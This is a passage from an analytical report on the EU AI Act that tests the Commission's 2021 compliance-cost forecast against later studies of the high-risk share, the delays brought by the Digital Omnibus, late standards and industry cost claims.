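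Two features of the study push its figure up. It did not apply Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the list of uses from the high-risk class, because the Commission had not yet published guidance on that exemption. It also did not separate out the vehicle and aviation laws under which the AI Act's requirements do not directly apply, even though it gave self-driving technology as an example of high-risk AI in transport.

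### How reliably people classify systems

Under the law, providers will do most of this classifying themselves, often without a lawyer. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) tested how employees handle the task. The three researchers work at Siemens, and two also work at the Technical University of Munich. They turned the final text of the AI Act into a web questionnaire with definitions and examples, and 78 employees of one large company used it. Eleven classified a real system while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone.

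In the observed group, half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. In the larger group, 21 of the 67 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU law already requires an outside body to check the product, which takes detailed knowledge of about 20 laws to answer. The term "safety component" also caused trouble, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. Hauer and colleagues could not resolve 21 cases, 8 of them because of this term.

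Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but had no answer key, so they could not calculate an error rate. Their results suggest that errors will be most common on the product-safety route, which accounted for 135 of the 160 high-risk cases that Hauer and colleagues found.

Even moderate error rates can distort a count of something uncommon. If the reviewers were right, the institute's five models wrongly flagged 55 of the 417 startups that were not high-risk, or 13%. If the true share of high-risk systems were 10%, a classifier that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 13% of the rest would report a share of about 22%. Most AI is low-risk, so a classifier has many more chances to wrongly flag a system than to miss a high-risk one. An accurate count therefore depends above all on a low rate of false alarms, and none of the four counts has an independent estimate of that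 rate.

### A share of what?

The institute concluded that the Commission's 5% to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups". The comparison is loose because the Commission's figure refers to applications, whereas the institute counted firms. For example, the study counts a firm with five products, one of them high-risk, as a high-risk startup, although only a fifth of its applications are high-risk.

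The institute's data could show how much this matters, since the models classified all 2,451 use cases, but the study doesn't report what share of them were high-risk. The share must be at least about 6%, because each of the 142 high-risk startups has at least one high-risk use case. Startups had an average of 3.9 use cases. If every use case had the same chance of being high-risk, independently of the firm's others, a chance of about 7% would be enough to make a quarter of startups high-risk. If instead every use case at a high-risk startup were high-risk, the share would be around 25%. A company that makes only medical software would fit that pattern, so the true share is probably well above 7%, though it may well be within the Commission's range.

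Hauer and colleagues counted projects and products, which is closer to what the Commission meant by applications. Their figure of 31% is therefore the more direct challenge to the Commission's forecast, even though they used an older draft of the Act and a self-selected sample.

Even a perfect census of applications would not give the number that the Commission's cost formula needs. One could measure the high-risk share of four different things:

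- **Systems developed.** This share shows how many products providers must bring into line with the law, and Hauer and colleagues come nearest to it.
- **Systems in use.** One recruitment tool may run in thousands of companies, each of which has to pay for human oversight. None of the four counts covers this.
- **Firms.** The share of firms with at least one high-risk product indicates how many need a quality management system. The 2026 study measures this for German startups.
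- **Money invested.** The Commission's formula needs this share, because it applies the percentage to AI spending.

The 2026 study's funding data come closest to measuring how much of the money spent on AI goes to high-risk systems. High-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, those with transparency duties €8.7 million and low-risk ones €5.7 million. If the data cover the three groups equally well, high-risk startups had raised about 27% of the total, which is close to their share of firms. However, a few large funding rounds dominate these averages, and a startup spends money on more than its riskiest product. The startups are also a tiny part of the market. Their funding totals about €2.6 billion, raised over several years, whereas the Commission's formula uses €65 billion for 2025 alone. Large companies, banks and hospitals account for much of the rest, and their mix of AI could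 be very different.

If a quarter of all AI spending went into high-risk systems, the Commission's figure of €3 billion for the whole market would imply a compliance cost of about €750 million, one and a half times the top of its range. The institute's bounds of 22.6% and 33.6% would give about €680 million and €1 billion. With the lower forecast of AI investment, €30 billion, a quarter share would cost about €350 million, which is within the range. The support study's higher unit cost would bring the total to €1.8 billion, before any conformity assessment. A wrong share could therefore make the forecast too low by a factor of two or three, and the choice of unit cost matters about as much.

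The separate estimate for outside checks looks more likely to be too low. The Commission assumed that 5% of all AI would need review by a notified body, at a total cost of about €100 million. In Hauer and colleagues' sample, 117 of the 514 cases (23%) were high-risk because they belonged to machinery, medical devices or similar products that an outside body must check. At that share, the cost would be about €450 million. The database probably over-represents medical projects, but even at half that share, the cost would be more than double the Commission's estimate.

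## What the law's implementation shows so far

Nobody can yet compare the 2021 cost forecast with what firms spend, because the duties it covers do not apply yet. Renda and colleagues expected the EU to enact the law in 2022 and estimated costs for 2025. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

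No firm had to meet these requirements in 2025, so the forecast for that year failed if read literally. It is fairer to read it as a forecast of compliance costs once the law applies, which can't be tested until at least 2028. The delay may even make one of its assumptions more realistic. The 36% business-as-usual factor was based on firms having about three years after enactment to prepare, and the law was enacted in 2024, with the first duties starting in 2027.

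Spending in the first year will also be a poor test of the cost estimates. A system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only if its provider later changes the design significantly. Costs will therefore build up as firms replace old products.

When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it conceded in its evidence for the amendment, the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act. To find early costs, the Commission had surveyed members of the AI Pact, companies that pledged to meet parts of the law early. It received 44 replies, nearly half from firms with more than 750 employees.

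The clearest figures for money already spent concern AI literacy. Since February 2025, firms have had to make sure that their staff understand the AI they work with, a duty that was not in the 2021 proposal. Of the firms that answered, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000 and 8% at more than €100,000. These costs are self-reported and come from a small number of firms that had volunteered to comply early.

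### What lawmakers changed after 2021

The most important change for the high-risk share is an exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems on the list of uses but not those on the product-safety route. A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

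- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's judgement.
- It prepares material for an assessment that someone else makes, for example by translating files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates traits such as their work performance or finances. Much recruitment and credit-scoring software therefore can't qualify. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and must document their reasons. The 2024 law also required them to register exempt systems in an EU database, a requirement that the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to drop.

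The Commission assumed in its staff document that at most 20% of high-risk systems could be exempt. Exempting 20% of all high-risk systems would lower the Commission's original range from 5–15% to 4–12%. But the effect is much smaller where most high-risk systems are products. In Hauer and colleagues' sample, only 25 of the 160 high-risk cases came from the list of uses, so exempting a fifth of those would lower the high-risk share from 31% to 30%.

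Lawmakers made several other changes, and most of them raise costs.

| Change from the 2021 proposal | Effect on the high-risk share | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| More listed uses, including most emotion recognition, life and health insurance pricing, exam monitoring and systems meant to sway elections | Up | Up |
| Bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools | Slightly down | Lost sales instead of compliance costs |
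| Narrower definition of AI | Unclear, since it removes both high-risk and other systems | Down |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Up for some deployers |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | None | Up for model developers, possibly down for firms that build on their models |
| AI literacy | None | Up for firms that develop or use AI |

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines whom the system could harm and how. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had drafted a template and would take comments until 15 January 2027. A good template would make the assessment cheaper, but any remaining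 cost would be additional to the 2021 aggregate, which left out deployers' costs.

The duties on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document these models and give information to firms that build on them. This could save some documentation work for a small firm that makes a recruitment tool from someone else's model. The 2021 formula counts neither the developers' added work nor the work the small firm might avoid, because it treats each AI system as something one provider builds from start to finish.

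### The draft guidelines

The number of systems classed as high-risk also depends on how authorities interpret the law. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published a draft on 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover both routes into the high-risk class and give examples of systems inside and outside it. The Commission's page still lists them as a draft, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark, according to its *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*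 (2026).

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, DIHK (2026), responded to the draft on 20 July, objecting that several passages would put too much software in the high-risk class. Under one passage, a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently limits its use. This could greatly affect the share of AI that is high-risk, since firms sell many general-purpose assistants this way. A provider can avoid this by excluding high-risk uses in its terms and marketing, so the share will depend partly on how firms word them.

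DIHK also worried about the term "safety component", which had already caused difficulty for people classifying systems in earlier studies. It wanted the Commission to state that predictive maintenance, cybersecurity tools and software that balances network load are normally outside the high-risk class. It also criticised the order of the test for the list of high-risk uses, in which a firm first learns that its system is presumed high-risk and only then looks for an exemption. It argued that this order discourages small firms even when they would qualify for an exemption.

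Some of these requests are reasonable, especially the one for more examples. But DIHK's proposal that systems under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk goes too far. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so the proposal, taken at face value, would exempt a system from the high-risk rules for meeting one of them. DIHK itself accepted that software for screening and ranking job applicants may be high-risk, although a recruiter usually makes the final choice.

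The statement cites DIHK's 2026 digitalisation survey, in which 41% of companies already using AI expected a strong positive effect on their productivity. The statement is evidence that firms find the boundary unclear, but it is of little use for judging the 2021 forecast because it gives no figure for compliance costs or for the number of high-risk systems.

### Late standards and missing notified bodies

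The 2021 model's staff hours are based on a firm that already knows what to do, and include no time for working out what a requirement means. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications for the law's requirements, are supposed to settle what those requirements mean. A provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in October 2026 that the first standard, on quality management systems, had just appeared and that the others were still in development. That standard covers the cost item that the Commission left out in 2021.

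Without standards, a firm may pay lawyers to interpret the law and then pay again to adapt its procedures once a standard arrives. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry paper, estimated that compliance work takes 12 months or more even with a standard, and called this infeasible for startups. That estimate is in calendar time, so it does not contradict the support study's estimate in staff hours. But a firm that has to hold back a product for a year loses sales, and the Standard Cost Model does not include that loss.

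Standards also affect who has to check a system. DIHK warned that without them, providers may often need a costly outside assessment. This is true for remote biometric identification systems, which providers can check themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or equivalent specifications, and for some products under similar rules. Makers of recruitment or credit-scoring software can assess their own systems with or without standards.

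Firms that do need an outside check may struggle to find a notified body to carry it out. A national authority has to approve each body before it can start work, and many member states were late in setting up their authorities. The Commission acknowledged that providers might have to delay a launch or pay extra to use a body in another country. Its 2021 estimate included only the cost of the review, in effect assuming that a notified body would be available when needed.

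From the AI Pact survey, the Commission calculated that respondents expected the lack of standards to raise their costs by an average of 34%. In the survey, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no estimate. The average comes to 34% only if the 40% who gave no estimate are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave one, the average is about 57%, even if "more than 80%" is counted as exactly 80%.

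The percentages are also only possible with 15 or 30 respondents, so neither average is reliable. The extra cost would be €68 million to €204 million a year using the Commission's 34%, or about €113 million to €340 million using 57%.

Postponing the duties avoids this cost only if the standards are ready in time. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other guidance, with a latest possible start date. The timetable now has fixed dates instead, and in October 2026 nearly all of the standards were still missing.

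### The Commission's own new figures

The Commission published no new impact assessment with the Omnibus, saying that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. It did estimate the amendments' yearly savings in the staff document.

| Proposed measure | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the AI literacy duty with encouragement by governments | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
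| Start high-risk duties when standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision from member states to the EU | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop registering exempt systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |
| Total | | €297–433 million |

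More than half of the total comes from AI literacy. If the Commission's estimate is right, the AI literacy duty alone costs about as much as the Commission had expected all suppliers of high-risk systems to pay to comply with the requirements. But the estimate relies on a guess of €1,000 per firm, which the Commission set far below many of the survey answers because large firms were overrepresented in the survey and because companies train staff anyway.

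The Commission calculated the second-largest saving by taking the €100–500 million and the €100 million for outside checks from its own impact assessment and adding 34%, so the saving is not an independent check on the 2021 forecast. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates behind the EU's wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided", and that criticism applies here. The fourth row also contains an error. The Commission's stated assumptions give about 520 firms, but it seems to have reached 1,250 without accounting for the fact that only 41% of these companies use AI.

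The staff document estimates how many firms the high-risk duties would affect, a figure that was missing in 2021. The Commission started from the 222,750 EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI, 13.5% of all firms of that size. It assumed that a third of them also develop AI and that 10% of those developers have a high-risk system, which gives 7,425 firms. Only the number of firms using AI comes from data. If a quarter of the developers had a high-risk product, as in the appliedAI Institute's count of German startups, the estimate would be about 18,600.

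This makes it possible to estimate the cost of the quality management systems that the Commission excluded. If a quarter of the 7,425 firms had none, setting them up at the reduced price of €95,000 to €195,000 each would cost about €180 million to €360 million, as much as many of the estimates for all other costs. The Commission also expected some 7,000 small and medium-sized firms to qualify for a simplified quality management system under the Omnibus. If nearly all of them already had a full system, as the Commission assumed in 2021, a simpler one would save them little.

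The Commission's new calculations also use a wage of €40 an hour, because Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector was already €37.19 in 2020. The support study had used €32 for the same sector. At €40, the forecast of €6,000 to €7,000 per system becomes €7,500 to €8,750 before any other correction.

### DIGITALEUROPE's claim

Industry figures are much higher. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a firm with 50 workers making a high-risk product would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, then up to €150,000 a year.

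She attributed the lower figure to the 2021 support study. It matches the study's maximum first-year cost for a 50-person firm with no quality management system, €319,000. But her article covers makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment, many of which already have such a system. For a 100-person firm that only has to upgrade its existing system, the study's estimated one-off cost is €117,750 to €174,800.

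The upper figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl's note lists three amounts that add up to €600,000: €300,000 a year to operate, at least €200,000 to get certified, and €100,000 for staff. It is unclear from the wording whether the €300,000 is the sum of the other two amounts. If it is, she counted the same money twice. In either case, she includes an annual cost in what she calls an initial cost.

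DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the AI Act costs the whole economy €3.3 billion a year. Even if every affected firm paid her maximum of €150,000, reaching that total would take 22,000 firms, three times the Commission's number. The €31 billion in her headline does not appear in the body of the article. It equals Mueller's 2021 total, which covers all AI, and she also repeats his figure of a 20% fall in AI investment, so neither number is new evidence.

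Her most useful contribution is the example of a manufacturer whose production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but gave up the project after looking at the requirements. The story is anonymous, and one of the burdens she lists, the data protection impact assessment, comes from a different law. But it illustrates a loss that compliance budgets don't record, and Renda and colleagues had expected some firms to react this way.

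### The size of the AI market

The aggregate estimates also rest on forecasts that the EU would spend €32 billion to €66 billion on AI in 2025. The Commission reused its old totals in the staff document without replacing these forecasts.

Newer figures measure different things. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5%. For that share to equal €32–66 billion, the world total would have to be roughly €430–880 billion. Even a match would prove little, because investment figures can include data centres and chips, which the AI Act does not regulate. They can also leave out what foreign providers spend on systems they sell in Europe, although the Act applies to those providers.

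The Commission's count of firms allows a cruder check. Its assumptions imply that the EU has 74,250 AI developers, so the 2021 forecast works out at about €430,000 to €890,000 per developer, the price of three to five average AI systems. That is plausible, but the count leaves out foreign providers and firms with fewer than ten employees, and the share of AI users that also develop AI is an assumption.
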